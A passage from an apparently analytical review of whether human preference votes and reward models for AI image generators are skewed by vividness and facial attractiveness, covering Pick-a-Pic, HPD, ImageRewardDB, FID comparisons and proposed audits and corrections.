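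In *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) used eye tracking to measure how long 30 people looked at each image in a generated pair. Each person judged 60 pairs. Every pair came with its prompt and showed a photorealistic everyday scene. The researchers left out images with severe faults so that the differences would be subtle. Participants had no time limit and no instructions about what makes an image better, and they took an average of 11 seconds per pair.

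Participants were no more likely to choose the image they looked at first. This counts against the simplest explanation, that an image wins because it catches the eye. Looking patterns over the whole trial, excluding the last look, predicted the choice correctly in 68% of cases, against 50% by chance. In the final second, participants' gaze shifted towards the image they were about to choose, until they were looking at it about 80% of the time.

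Papadopoulos and colleagues did not measure colour, contrast or detail, so their results don't show whether vivid images attract longer looks or more votes. But their looking times suggest that gaze mostly matters when the two images are nearly tied, just as brightness mostly mattered when snack preferences were weak. Participants spent an average of 2.30 seconds on the image they chose and 2.13 seconds on the other, a split of 52% to 48%. With θ at 0.3, this split would reverse a preference only if the worse image were worth at least 96% as much as the better one. This calculation is rough, because averages hide trials in which people looked much longer at one image.

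Participants also switched between the images more often when they were less sure, at 0.38 times a second when they reported low confidence and 0.31 when they reported high confidence. If salience affects near-ties most, the more vivid image should win more often in trials with a lot of switching. The 150 pairs from this study would be enough for a first test, since a program can measure each image's colourfulness and edge density.

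Looking longer at an option can be a result of liking it as well as a cause. Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths (2021), in *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling*, calculated that someone who wants to make a good choice with little time and effort should look at options that seem valuable but whose value is still uncertain. Real eye movements fit this pattern reasonably well. A person might therefore look longer at the orange harbour because they already think it could be the better image. That cannot be the whole explanation, because people also choose an option more often when experimenters show it to them for longer.

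Having both images in view may also protect against this effect. According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Peripheral visual information affects choice* (2023), Antonio Rangel and colleagues found that seeing the other option from the corner of the eye helps people make good decisions. They suggest that people may be easier to influence when they see one item at a time, as they often do in online shops. Showing images separately, as recommended in the loudspeaker example, could reduce one distortion and increase another.

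### Natural colour and preferred colour

In experiments published in the 1990s, the colour scientists Huib de Ridder, Frans Blommaert and Elena Fedorovskaya altered photographs by multiplying the colour strength of every pixel by a constant while keeping its lightness and hue the same. People then rated the results for naturalness and, separately, for quality. The two ratings mostly rose and fell together, but people preferred pictures slightly more colourful than the ones they found most natural. Beyond a certain point, more colour lowered both ratings.

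These ratings were given on a scale, not as votes between pairs, so a mild taste for extra colour does not depend on the side-by-side view. The taste is therefore harder to call a bias if the standard is considered preference, though it still departs from realism. Side-by-side votes could reflect this ordinary liking for colour, an effect of comparison, or both. Researchers would have to collect ratings and votes for the same images to separate the two.

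The downturn matters for any test of premise 1 because the more colourful image should tend to win when both are duller than people like, but lose when both are already too colourful. A study that averaged over all pairs could therefore find little or no effect of colour even if colour affected most of the votes. Images made at a high guidance scale may already exceed the preferred level, whereas de Ridder and colleagues started from ordinary photographs.

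### Weak predictors and differing tastes

*Aesthetics Without Semantics* (Parraga, Penacchio and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research and describes colour, contrast and similar features as modest predictors of what people will like, with small effects and large differences between viewers. People agree fairly well about pictures of real scenes and much less about unfamiliar abstract images. In one study the paper cites, which used faces, single objects and noise patterns, differences between viewers accounted for most of the variation in ratings. One voter's taste for saturated skies may therefore be a poor predictor of another's.

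The choice of images can also change the result. Parraga and colleagues argue that most collections used in this research contain mainly beautiful pictures, because people seldom upload ugly ones. They built a collection of 10,426 natural scenes that included deliberately ugly images, and had 100 people rate each. Adding ugly images to a set of mostly beautiful ones could weaken or even reverse the measured link between a feature and people's ratings. Votes comparing the best current generators may have the same problem, since few of their images are bad.

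A weak effect on individual voters can still change a ranking. Random differences in taste tend to cancel out over thousands of votes, but a small preference shared by most voters does not. Suppose two generators are equally good except that one always makes the more vivid image, and voters choose that image 55% of the time. Under the Elo formula, the more vivid generator would be about 35 points ahead. In November 2026, the top two generators in Arena's art category were only 4 points apart.

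## What the image preference datasets show

A 55% preference for the more vivid image would be easy to detect in hundreds of thousands of votes if someone measured the images' vividness and the votes were independent. Many votes in Pick-a-Pic are not independent, because the winning image stays on the screen. In the other large datasets, annotators had instructions about what to look for. Both facts limit what researchers can learn about premise 1 from the votes.

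### Pick-a-Pic's volunteers

Kirstain and colleagues recruited volunteers through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. The app asked them only which image they preferred, without listing qualities to consider. In a pilot, the researchers also tried pairs without a tie option and sets of four images. Pairs with a tie option kept users more engaged and produced better agreement between them.

Users had to log in with a Gmail or Discord account, and the app capped each person at 1,000 interactions, a limit the researchers raised from time to time. They banned people who generated pornographic or otherwise unsuitable images, ran several copies of the app at once, or judged "at an unreasonably fast pace". They don't say how fast that was or report a typical decision time. The ban would catch someone who clicked without looking, but perhaps not someone who spent two seconds on every pair. The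 time stamps in the data could help estimate decision times, but the gap between two choices gives only an upper limit for the later one because it includes the wait for a new image.

By the time of the paper, the app had collected 968,965 judgments from 6,394 users. The 583,747 rows in the training set come from 4,375 users and 37,523 prompts, an average of 133 rows per user and 16 per prompt. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023), which introduced HPD v2, reports that prompts appearing more than 50 times make up only 4.7% of Pick-a-Pic's prompts but 34.9% of its rows.

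### When the winner stays on screen

Suppose an image has a probability q of beating each new rival. Leaving ties aside, and assuming the user keeps going, it will win an average of

q / (1 − q)

comparisons before it loses one. An ordinary image, with q = 0.5, wins once. An image with q = 0.8 wins four times, and one with q = 0.9 wins nine times. A single striking image can therefore win more than half of the 16 comparisons that an average prompt contributes.

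If the orange harbour image wins nine times in a row, a researcher who treats each row as separate evidence will count nine preferences for stronger colour. But all nine are about one image, which the user may have kept for its boats. On another prompt, a grey image may win nine times for similar reasons. Over thousands of prompts these accidents tend to cancel out, so they don't bias the average towards colour, but they make it much less precise than the number of rows suggests.

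In Pick-a-Pic, an image that has stayed on screen has already won at least one comparison, so it is probably better than average in ways the researcher hasn't measured. When users choose a dull image that has won several rounds over a vivid new one, the reason may have little to do with colour. Analyses of the dataset should therefore account for which image was already on screen, and researchers can work this out from the image identifiers and time stamps.

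The rule also hides inconsistent choices. Researchers often check people's judgments for circles, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Pick-a-Pic removes each rejected image and never pairs it with later ones, so a user could choose almost at random without producing a circle.

When Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore, they gave each row less weight the more often its prompt appeared. This stops frequent prompts from dominating the training, but a striking image still has most of the wins within each prompt. Their test set avoids repetition because each of its 500 rows has a different prompt from a different user.

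### What the other datasets ask people to do

The written instructions given to annotators for ImageRewardDB, HPD v2 and HPD v3 all discouraged judging images by prompt fidelity alone.

| Dataset | Who judged | What they saw | What they were told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | Volunteers, on their own prompts | Two images, with the loser replaced | Choose the one you prefer |
| ImageRewardDB | Trained annotators | Four to nine images, rated singly and then ranked | Errors and harmful content usually matter more than prompt match |
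| HPD v2 | 50 paid labellers and 7 checkers | Four images in the training set, nine or ten in the test set | A clear advantage in appearance and soundness outranks prompt match |
| HPD v3 | Screened annotators, plus choices by Midjourney users | Two images in the annotated part | Weigh detail, artistry, aesthetics and other qualities together |

For ImageRewardDB, Xu and colleagues had annotators rate each image from 1 to 7 on overall quality, match to the prompt and "fidelity", which their instructions use to mean that objects are correctly formed. Annotators also ticked boxes for problems such as malformed bodies. They then ranked the images, and the system rejected any ranking that contradicted their ratings. This procedure is closer to judging images one at a time than Pick-a-Pic's is. If side-by-side viewing adds to the appeal of vivid images, the effect should be weaker in ImageRewardDB.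 Comparing the two datasets would give only suggestive evidence, though, because their judges, prompts and generators also differ.

Wu and colleagues illustrate their instructions for HPD v2 with the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head". One image shows a well-drawn cat with elf ears instead of horns, and the other is blurred and badly deformed. Annotators had to rank the cat with elf ears first, and to rely on the prompt mainly when two images were about equally attractive. An HPD v2 annotator who ranks a more attractive image above a more accurate one may therefore be following the instructions.

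Many users of image generators add style words to their prompts. In the main source of prompts for HPD v2, 28.5% contained "artstation", the name of an art website. Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT remove words about resolution, sharpness, light, image quality, artists and websites, then generated the images from the rewritten prompts. A request for "a harbour in soft, dim light" could lose its last four words. As a result, HPD v2 probably contains fewer prompts for muted images, and so fewer pairs in which the muted image is clearly the right answer.

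Fine detail is the first quality mentioned in the HPD v3 guideline. Annotators must also ignore image size and consider more than how well the image matches the text. If the more detailed image usually wins in HPD v3, researchers can't tell whether annotators like detail or are following the guideline.

Ma and colleagues give decision times for two example pairs in HPD v3. Annotators averaged 9.56 seconds on one and 5.74 seconds on the other, with individual times ranging from just under one second to almost 23 seconds. Some of these judgments were quick, but two pairs out of more than a million are too few to show what was typical. Neither Kirstain and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues publish decision times for their datasets.

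### How noisy the choices are

Kirstain et al. asked friends and colleagues, whom they call experts, to judge the Pick-a-Pic test pairs without knowing what the users had wanted from their prompts. An expert earned one point for giving the same answer as the user and half a point if only one of them called a tie. The experts scored 68.0%, compared with 70.5% for PickScore and 56.8% for random answers.

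Some of the disagreement must come from differences in taste or purpose, and some from careless clicking. The score can't separate these causes or show how often users would repeat their own choices. Random noise such as careless clicking would weaken any measured effect of vividness but would not create one.

Close contests are another source of noise. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Wilson Lee (2026) grouped Pick-a-Pic's votes by prompt and pair of generators, leaving out ties. Of the 5,016 groups with at least ten votes, 710 (14.2%) split 60 to 40 or closer. The experiments on snacks and eye movements suggest that salience matters most when two options are nearly equal, so these groups are a good place to look for its effect.

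The 14.2% figure, however, describes contests between generators, and each group can contain many different images. Under the winner-stays rule, one image can appear in nine of a group's ten votes and win them all. The result looks like a lopsided win for its generator, although the user may only have liked that one image. The true share of near-ties between individual images could be much higher.

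Agreement in the other datasets depends heavily on how much the images differ in quality. Pairs of HPD v2 annotators agreed 78.1% of the time on average. They agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but only 65.2% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with 1.4. In ImageRewardDB, where all the images came from versions of Stable Diffusion, average agreement was 65.3%.

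Ma and colleagues tried to reduce noise in HPD v3 by having 9 to 19 people judge each pair. Before starting, annotators had to agree with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. The researchers trained their reward model only on the annotated pairs with a confidence level above 95%, along with votes from other sources such as Pick-a-Pic. This threshold discards most near-ties among the annotated pairs, where a small effect of vividness would be easiest to find. It doesn't remove a bias that nearly everyone shares, because if all 19 annotators are drawn to the brighter image, their agreement keeps the pair in the training data.

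### Higher guidance and more votes

The most direct evidence for premise 1 in Pick-a-Pic comes from comparing guidance scales. Kirstain and colleagues looked at pairs of images generated by an early version of Stable Diffusion XL at different guidance scales. People usually preferred images made at a scale of 9 to images made at 3, as premise 1 predicts, since higher guidance tends to increase saturation and contrast.

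Higher guidance can strengthen colour, but it also improves prompt fidelity and can repair distorted objects. Suppose an image generated at a guidance scale of 9 wins 70 of 100 comparisons against one generated at a lower scale. The votes can't show whether the 20 wins above an even split came from those improvements, from stronger colour, or equally from both.

A finding from ImageRewardDB has the same weakness. Xu and colleagues sorted prompts by the proportion of phrases such as "8k" and "highly detailed", which users add to try to get a better picture. Average ratings for overall satisfaction, prompt match and well-formed objects all generally rose with this proportion, so annotators may have been responding to better images and not just to more detail.

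### Why people disagreed with FID

Kirstain and colleagues also found that people tended to prefer the generators whose images were statistically least like photographs. The measure of likeness was the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which compares a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones. A neural network called Inception first turns every image into a long list of numbers describing its visual features. FID then compares the averages of these numbers (μ) and the way they vary together (the covariance, Σ) in the real set, r, and the generated set, g:

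FID = |μr − μg|² + Tr(Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^½)

Tr means the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. With only one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the feature averages 5 in the photographs and 7 in the generated images, with standard deviations of 2 and 3, the FID is 4 + 1 = 5. A lower score means the generated images resemble the photographs more closely.

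The researchers took 100 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with written descriptions. They generated nine images for each caption, using three generators at guidance scales of 3, 6 and 9, and asked their experts to rank them. They then calculated how often each combination of generator and guidance scale beat the others according to the experts and according to FID. The two sets of win rates had a correlation of −0.900. The correlation between the experts' win rates and PickScore's was 0.917.

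FID doesn't use the prompt, so Kirstain and colleagues had expected a correlation near zero. They hypothesize that high guidance makes images more vivid, which people like, but also moves them away from the photographs, which makes FID worse. They did not measure how vivid the images were.

Xu and colleagues' results give the hypothesis some support. Across six generators, they found a rank correlation of only 0.09 between FID and human judgments. To get the FID scores, they searched for each generator's best guidance scale between 1.5 and 5, except for DALL-E 2, whose score they took from its developers. The strong negative correlation may therefore appear only when researchers deliberately vary guidance. The contrast between the two studies is weak evidence for this, because one covered only nine combinations and the other only six generators, and they used different prompts.

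Even a correlation of −0.900 doesn't mean that people preferred less realistic images. FID scores sets of images, so a generator can score poorly because its images are too similar to one another, even if each would pass for a photograph. An expert who ranks nine images for one caption can't see that lack of variety. FID would then be detecting a fault in the whole set, as Linus Lee wanted, without the experts having misjudged any single image.

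### Pleasing images and faithful ones

PickScore's choices give some indication of which images people preferred in its training data. Kirstain and colleagues built PickScore from CLIP-H, a caption-matching network, and compared the two models' choices. Looking through examples, they noticed that PickScore often picked the more pleasing image, sometimes even when it was less faithful to the prompt, but they don't report a rate. When each model chose the best of a hundred images, PickScore's choice had the higher score from an automatic aesthetics predictor for 68.5% of prompts.

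Appearance alone, however, predicts Pick-a-Pic's votes poorly. The aesthetics predictor, which ignores the prompt, scored 56.8% on the test set, the same as random answers. CLIP-H did slightly better, at 60.8%. On HPD v2 the aesthetics predictor did better, at 76.8% against 65.1% for CLIP-H. This difference isn't surprising, because HPD v2's instructions favour appearance and its test set includes several weak generators whose faults are obvious without the prompt.

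The Pick-a-Pic result counts against the idea that users simply chose the prettier picture. It is weaker evidence against a preference for vivid images, because an aesthetics predictor has its own biases. Ma and colleagues found, for example, that an open-source predictor was strongly biased toward oil paintings. Users could still have favoured saturated images that such a predictor scored low.

These Pick-a-Pic findings date from 2023, when the generators were Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and early versions of Stable Diffusion XL. These models often made serious errors, especially at low guidance, and users had good reason to choose whichever image was coherent. Current generators make fewer such errors, so colour and detail could decide more votes. But their images may also all be vivid enough that a little more colour no longer helps an image win.

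### Photographs and restored images

Real photographs could serve as a standard of realism, since a vote for a generated image over a photograph is at least a vote for something artificial. HPD v2 includes 28,272 photographs from MS-COCO, each compared with images generated from its caption. Wu and colleagues report how often annotators agreed on these pairs, but not how often the photographs won.

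Two annotators comparing a photograph with a DALL-E 2 image agreed 67.3% of the time, but this figure doesn't show which type of image they preferred. Agreement would be the same if every annotator had a 79% chance of choosing the photograph or if every annotator had a 79% chance of choosing the generated image. It would also be the same if annotators all chose the same image in about a third of the pairs, whether photograph or generated, and chose at random in the rest.

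HPD v3 contains 57,759 photographs, which Ma and colleagues selected by scoring photographs from the internet with an aesthetics model and keeping the top 10% in each category. Their main paper gives no win rate for photographs. The supplement describes one comparison between a photograph and an image from Stable Diffusion 3, but it reports the result inconsistently, as both 19 out of 19 and 94.7%, and describes the comparison as a test of which image was synthetic. Even a reliable win rate would be hard to interpret, because photographs selected this way may be more vivid than the generated images.

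Super-resolution programs take a small or damaged image and produce a large, sharp one, inventing the missing detail. They allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can damage a good photograph, have a program restore it, and compare the result with the original. Song, Quan and colleagues (2026) did this with eight programs in *RefReward-SR* to build the RefSR-18K dataset. Annotators saw the damaged image beside four candidates, which could include the original, and ranked the candidates. At least three people ranked each group.

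Annotators usually preferred the original image. They chose the output of a program called HYPIR over it in 12.8% of comparisons, and the output of another, LucidFlux, in 14.2%. Sharpness also seems to have mattered less than one might expect. MUSIQ is an automatic measure of the kind that Song and colleagues say is good at assessing sharpness and texture. Its scores matched the human rankings only 60.9% of the time, while annotators agreed with one another 84.7% of the time. HYPIR scored fairly low on such measures, yet people preferred its images to those of any other program.

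These results show that people can usually recognise the faithful image when they have a reference and know what to look for. Song and colleagues told annotators to watch for invented objects, distorted shapes and anything inconsistent with the damaged image. Pick-a-Pic users had neither these instructions nor a reference. The 12.8% and 14.2% can't be read as rates of salience bias, because some of the original photographs may have had flaws, and Song and colleagues don't report whether the winning restorations were sharper or more colourful than the originals.

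### How to audit the votes

The images needed to test premise 1 directly already exist. Wu and colleagues plot the colour and brightness of each generator's images in HPD v2's test set, but they don't relate these measurements to which images won. An audit would do this for each pair.

For Pick-a-Pic, the best rows to use are the first comparisons after each new prompt, because neither image has yet survived a round. A program would measure colourfulness, contrast and edge density in both images and subtract one from the other. To put the three differences on a common scale, the researcher would divide each by its standard deviation across all pairs. A logistic regression, which is the Bradley–Terry model with measured features added, would then estimate how much each difference matters:

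log [ P(A chosen) / P(B chosen) ] = b₁ΔK + b₂ΔC + b₃ΔE + b₄ΔF + g(A) − g(B)

ΔK, ΔC and ΔE are the differences in colourfulness, contrast and edge density, and ΔF is the difference in prompt fidelity. g(A) and g(B) are the general quality of each generator at its guidance scale. If b₁ were 0.2 and everything else in the formula were equal, raters would prefer an image one standard deviation more colourful than the other 55% of the time.

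Including the guidance scale in g keeps the other improvements that come with high guidance out of the estimated effect of colour. The estimate then relies on differences between images made at the same settings, which come largely from the random noise at the start of generation. The researcher could also fit the regression separately to muted and vivid pairs to check whether extra colour stops helping beyond a certain point.

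Prompt fidelity is the hardest term to measure. PickScore would be a bad measure of it because Kirstain and colleagues trained it on the same kind of votes, so its score would include any preference the voters had for vividness. Human answers to specific questions, such as whether the picture shows fog, would be better. If the measure is inaccurate, the estimate for colour will include some of the effect of fidelity, since high-quality images may be both more faithful and more vivid.

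Pick-a-Pic is large enough for this. Lee gives a rule of thumb for the number of independent votes, without ties, needed for a 90% chance of detecting a preference:

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

where δ is the distance from an even split. A preference of 55% requires about 1,050 votes, and one of 51% requires about 26,300. With one row for each of the 37,523 training prompts, a simple count could detect even a 51% preference if fewer than about 30% of the rows were ties. The full regression would need more votes, because the measurements overlap.

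An audit would still show only that vividness and winning are correlated. To test whether vividness causes wins, researchers could take ordinary pairs of different images and raise the saturation of one randomly chosen image in each pair before anyone votes. If the orange harbour picture wins 54% of votes when it gets the boost and 48% when its rival does, the saturation change caused the six-point difference, because nothing else changed. The same method works for brightness and contrast. Detail is harder to test this way, since sharpening an image strengthens only existing edges, and adding rigging to the boats would change what the picture shows.

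## A controlled test with attractive faces

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, followed one feature, facial attractiveness, from people's rankings to a simulated leaderboard, reward models and newly generated images. Attractiveness suits this purpose because it should not affect an image's fidelity.

### The halo effect

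In the halo effect, an overall impression of a person influences judgments of their separate qualities, and good looks produce a well-known form of it. In *What is beautiful is still good*, Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) used a beauty filter to make a more attractive version of each of 462 faces, then had 2,748 people rate a mixture of originals and filtered versions. Nobody saw both versions of the same face. The filtered versions also got higher ratings than the originals for intelligence, trustworthiness, sociability and happiness.

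The effect can spread from people to things they have made. *The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment by Landy and Sigall in which male students rated an essay higher when they thought the writer was an attractive woman than when they thought she was an unattractive one, especially if the essay was poor. An attractive face could plausibly also raise the ranking of a picture it appears in.

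### How people ranked the faces

Mannering and colleagues recruited people online and used the answers of 47 of them. Each person ranked the four faces in each of 20 sets. The researchers told them that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and the others by "aesthetic preference". After ranking the faces, participants rated each one from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

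The main test uses only the two photographs in each set, not the generated faces. The researchers subtracted the attractiveness of the lower-ranked face from that of the higher-ranked one. Neither photograph can contain a generator's mistakes, so someone judging fidelity alone should have little reason to favour the better-looking person. The photographs could still differ in lighting or focus, although none carried the collection's "blurry" label.

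Participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, under both the fidelity instruction (p = 0.0018) and the aesthetic one (p = 0.0006). The tendency was stronger under the aesthetic instruction (one-sided p = 0.028), but a two-sided test would roughly double the p-value to 0.056, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. People who took longer over the survey tended to show less of the bias, but this trend was not statistically significant.

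The sample is small for comparing instructions. The researchers averaged each person's answers, which is the right way to handle repeated judgments but leaves 47 averages split between two groups. They don't report the average difference in attractiveness points, so readers can tell from the p-values that an effect probably exists, but not how large it is.

### Whether liking came first

Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so their rankings could have influenced their ratings. For example, someone might rank a photograph first for its lighting and then find the face more attractive.

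Nisbett and Wilson showed that liking someone can change how you judge their looks. They had 118 students watch an interview with a Belgian instructor, who acted warmly in one version and coldly in the other. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, and most who saw the cold one found it irritating. When other students watched without sound, they rated his appearance about the same in both versions.

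Makowski, Te and colleagues, in *Too beautiful to be fake*, showed people 109 real faces for half a second each and had them rate how attractive each one was. They then falsely told them that about half the faces were AI-generated, and showed the faces again. Participants called 44% of them fake. Among faces of the sex they were attracted to, men were more likely to call the attractive ones real, while women were more likely to call both the most and the least attractive ones real. The men's result also appeared when the researchers used attractiveness scores from other people, which the participants' own liking could not have affected.

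The effect explained only about 2% of the variation in answers, but it suggests that some people who rank an attractive face higher for fidelity are making an honest mistake about which picture looks more real.

### The simulated leaderboard

Mannering and colleagues next used their participants' rankings to simulate Elo contests between real and generated faces. Both teams started at 1500. After each vote, the program added to the winner's rating, and took from the loser's,

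64 × (1 − the winner's predicted chance of winning)

so the first vote moved 32 points. The researchers ran each contest 10,000 times with the votes in random order and averaged the final ratings.

| | Less attractive real faces against more attractive generated ones | More attractive real faces against less attractive generated ones |
|---|---|---|
| Average attractiveness, real | 34.1 | 63.5 |
| Average attractiveness, generated | 67.9 | 53.7 |
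| Result, fidelity instruction | Generated lead by 117 | Generated lead by 3 |
| Result, aesthetic instruction | Generated lead by 131 | Real lead by 24 |
| Result, everyone | Generated lead by 124 | Real lead by 12 |

A lead of 124 points corresponds to winning about 67% of votes, and a lead of 12 to winning about 52%. The two contests were unequal, so these leads alone don't show that generated faces have a large advantage of their own. The generated faces were 33.8 points more attractive in the first contest, while the real faces were only 9.8 points more attractive in the second.

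A straight line through the two overall results gives about 3.1 Elo points for each point of attractiveness, and a lead of about 19 Elo points for the generated faces if both teams were equally attractive. Any two results fit a line, so these are only rough estimates. But when the researchers repeated the simulation for a range of attractiveness gaps, the real faces' rating generally rose as their attractiveness increased relative to the generated faces.

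The gaps were unequal because participants rated the generated faces more attractive on average, at about 61 against 49 for the photographs. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* also reports higher attractiveness ratings for AI-generated faces.

The simulation probably overstates the effect. The researchers used participants' attractiveness ratings to choose the teams, and if ranking a face low also made people rate it as less attractive, the "less attractive" team would start with extra low-ranked faces. The standard error of 0.6 points is also misleadingly small, because it accounts only for the random order of the votes, not for how another 47 people might have voted. Mannering and colleagues describe the contests as constructed scenarios that reveal a vulnerability, not as measurements of any existing leaderboard. A public leaderboard also collects votes on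 images without faces, such as harbours and logos.

### Reward models and the ImageReward exception

To test reward models, the researchers used an editing program to strengthen or weaken one of 40 features at a time, such as age, make-up or attractiveness, in 100 CelebA-HQ faces. This produced 16,000 images. They measured how closely each model's score followed the strength of each edit, using the caption "a photo of a face" for every image. MPS is another reward model trained on human preferences, and HPSv2.1 is a version of the model trained on the HPD v2 data.

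| Reward model | Correlation with attractiveness edits | Feature with the strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Attractiveness |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Attractiveness |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Attractiveness |
| MPS | 0.49 | Attractiveness |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |

Attractiveness was not among the five strongest features for CLIP, which was not trained on human preferences. PickScore is CLIP with added preference training, so that training probably caused its bias.

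The editing program may have changed other things along with attractiveness, including image quality, so Mannering and colleagues also used unedited photographs. They focused on HPSv3, the only one of the five whose training data included real photographs. Its scores correlated at 0.35 with attractiveness labels in each of two collections, so attractiveness accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores. When the researchers predicted HPSv3's scores from all 40 features and gradually removed the weaker predictors, attractiveness was the last one left.

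ImageReward's result could come from its training data, ImageRewardDB. Its annotation instructions put less weight on personal taste than those of the other datasets, and annotators had to rate each image before ranking the set. When the researchers replaced the standard caption with a language model's description of each image, ImageReward's correlation with attractiveness disappeared, but the other models' correlations remained.

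The network underlying each reward model could also matter. Mingyang Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, notes that ImageReward uses the BLIP network, whereas PickScore and HPSv2 use CLIP. HPSv3 counts somewhat against this explanation, because it uses neither and still has a correlation of 0.52. Training the same network on each dataset would settle the question.

However, ImageReward still has this problem. Mannering and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) to make an attractive face with misshapen irises and unnatural teeth, then used GPT-Image-2 (2026) to turn a blurred copy of it into an unattractive face with no obvious faults. ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS all scored the Stable Diffusion face higher.

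### Asking for an unattractive face

The researchers also optimized generated images to score higher on a reward model, HPSv2.1. They used ReNO, which leaves the generator unchanged but repeatedly adjusts its random starting noise to raise the score. The prompt was "a photo of an unattractive face". A separate network, trained on people's ratings of real photographs, measured attractiveness from 0 to 1.

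After 20 adjustments, the average attractiveness of faces had risen from 0.15 to 0.87 for the generator PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 for SDXL-Turbo. HPSv2.1's scores rose for both generators, although the images matched the prompt less well. That mismatch would matter to anyone who needed an ordinary-looking character for a story.

In a smaller test with PixArt-α, faces also became more attractive when the prompt was "a photo of a face", which suggests that the effect isn't only due to HPSv2.1 handling the word "unattractive" badly. The test covered 300 images and three prompts. According to an automatic classifier, 61 faces changed from male to female and three changed from female to male. Most of the faces that changed age group became younger.

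Training the generator had a similar effect. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1 and trained a face generator with PickScore, and average attractiveness rose over three rounds in both cases.

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) found other changes in images optimised with ReNO. With PickScore, the rate of sexualised images rose by an average of 19% for female subjects and 7% for male ones. With ImageReward or HPS, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the images of Black subjects as White after optimisation. Attractiveness may therefore be one part of a wider shift in who appears in the images and how they are depicted.

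All these measurements of generated images come from automatic classifiers. The attractiveness network matched CelebA's yes-or-no labels 81% of the time, and no human panel confirmed that the optimised faces were more attractive.

### Correcting the scores

Mannering and colleagues propose a correction that can be applied to a finished reward model. If S is the original score and A is the face's predicted attractiveness, the corrected score is

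Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁

When β₀ is negative, a more attractive face loses more points. To find β₀ and β₁, a program minimises

‖S − Ŝ‖² + λ × I(A; Ŝ)

The first term keeps the corrected scores close to the original ones. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the corrected score, which is zero when the two are independent. A larger λ gives more weight to removing this dependence relative to preserving the original scores.

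For each of five generators, the researchers used 1,000 images to set the correction and another 9,000 to test it. The correlation between HPSv3's scores and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09 on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5. Across all 20 combinations of generator and reward model, the correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the correction and from −0.01 to 0.11 after it. Even before the correction, the correlations were well below those for edited faces, presumably because ordinary images differ in many more ways.

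The correction removes most of the measured link, but the researchers did not check whether the new scores agree better with people's judgments of fidelity. If a generator's more attractive faces also have fewer distortions, the correction will penalise some real quality.

A similar correction for colour would be easier in one respect, because a program can calculate saturation directly instead of predicting it from people's ratings. But it would have to take the prompt into account. Most prompts for a face don't indicate how attractive it should be, whereas a prompt for a fruit stall or a foggy street implies how colourful the image should be, even if it doesn't mention colour.

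### From attractiveness to vividness

The face study makes it more plausible that vividness could influence votes, reward models and generated images in the same way, but it did not measure vividness. An attractive face affects people's judgment because of what they think of the person, whereas strong colour is a property of the picture itself, and sometimes a desirable one. The study also covered only portraits. Its participants ranked four images with no time limit, so it provides little evidence about quick choices between two.

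Attractiveness and vividness may not be fully separate in these images. Gulati and colleagues cite research showing that make-up increases facial contrast, which makes faces look more attractive. Mannering and colleagues did not measure the faces' colour or contrast, so vividness could account for some of their result.

Mingyang Xu came closer to testing vividness by changing the lightness, hue or sharpness of 210 real photographs of faces and comparing reward models' scores before and after. PickScore gave lower scores when the skin became either lighter or darker, and when the hues changed. But it gave higher scores to strongly blurred photographs, whereas a bias towards sharpness would have lowered them. ImageReward gave lower scores to blurred photographs and slightly higher ones to those with altered hues. Xu didn't vary saturation or contrast separately.

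A saturation version of the face study could start with real photographs of many subjects, such as fruit stalls, kitchens and foggy streets. A program could strengthen the colours, as de Ridder, Blommaert and Fedorovskaya did in *Naturalness and image quality* (1995) with only ten participants. De Ridder (1996), in *Naturalness and Image Quality*, found that the preference for extra colour was strongest at the photographs' original lightness and weakened as they became darker, so the new experiment should include dark scenes.

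One photograph in each pair, chosen at random, would have its saturation boosted, as in the test proposed for ordinary pairs of generated images. Participants would believe that both photographs were generated. Half the participants would choose by fidelity and half by preference. Because a program sets the saturation, nobody would have to rate it afterwards, which avoids the problem with the attractiveness ratings. If the boosted photographs won 58% of preference votes but only 50% of fidelity votes, that would mean people can set aside their taste for colour when asked. If they won 58% of both, the instruction to judge fidelity would not have helped.

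The original photograph would be an imperfect standard. In *Human vs Objective Evaluation of Colourisation Performance* (2022), people tended to prefer more saturated images and rated many altered versions above the originals. Some cameras record duller colours than the scene had, so a small boost could make the photograph more accurate. The researchers could avoid this by photographing a colour chart in each scene and using it to correct the colours of the unboosted version.

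The experiment would also need many more people than the face study, because 20 votes from one person are not independent. The reward models could then score the same edited photographs, with captions that describe each scene but don't mention colour.

To test the effect of fine detail, a photographer could shoot the same kitchen table under the same light, first with three objects on it and then with twelve. The prompt "A kitchen table" would describe both pictures equally well, so prompt fidelity could not explain a consistent preference for the crowded one.

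## Whether the choice holds under a different question, more time or a trained judge

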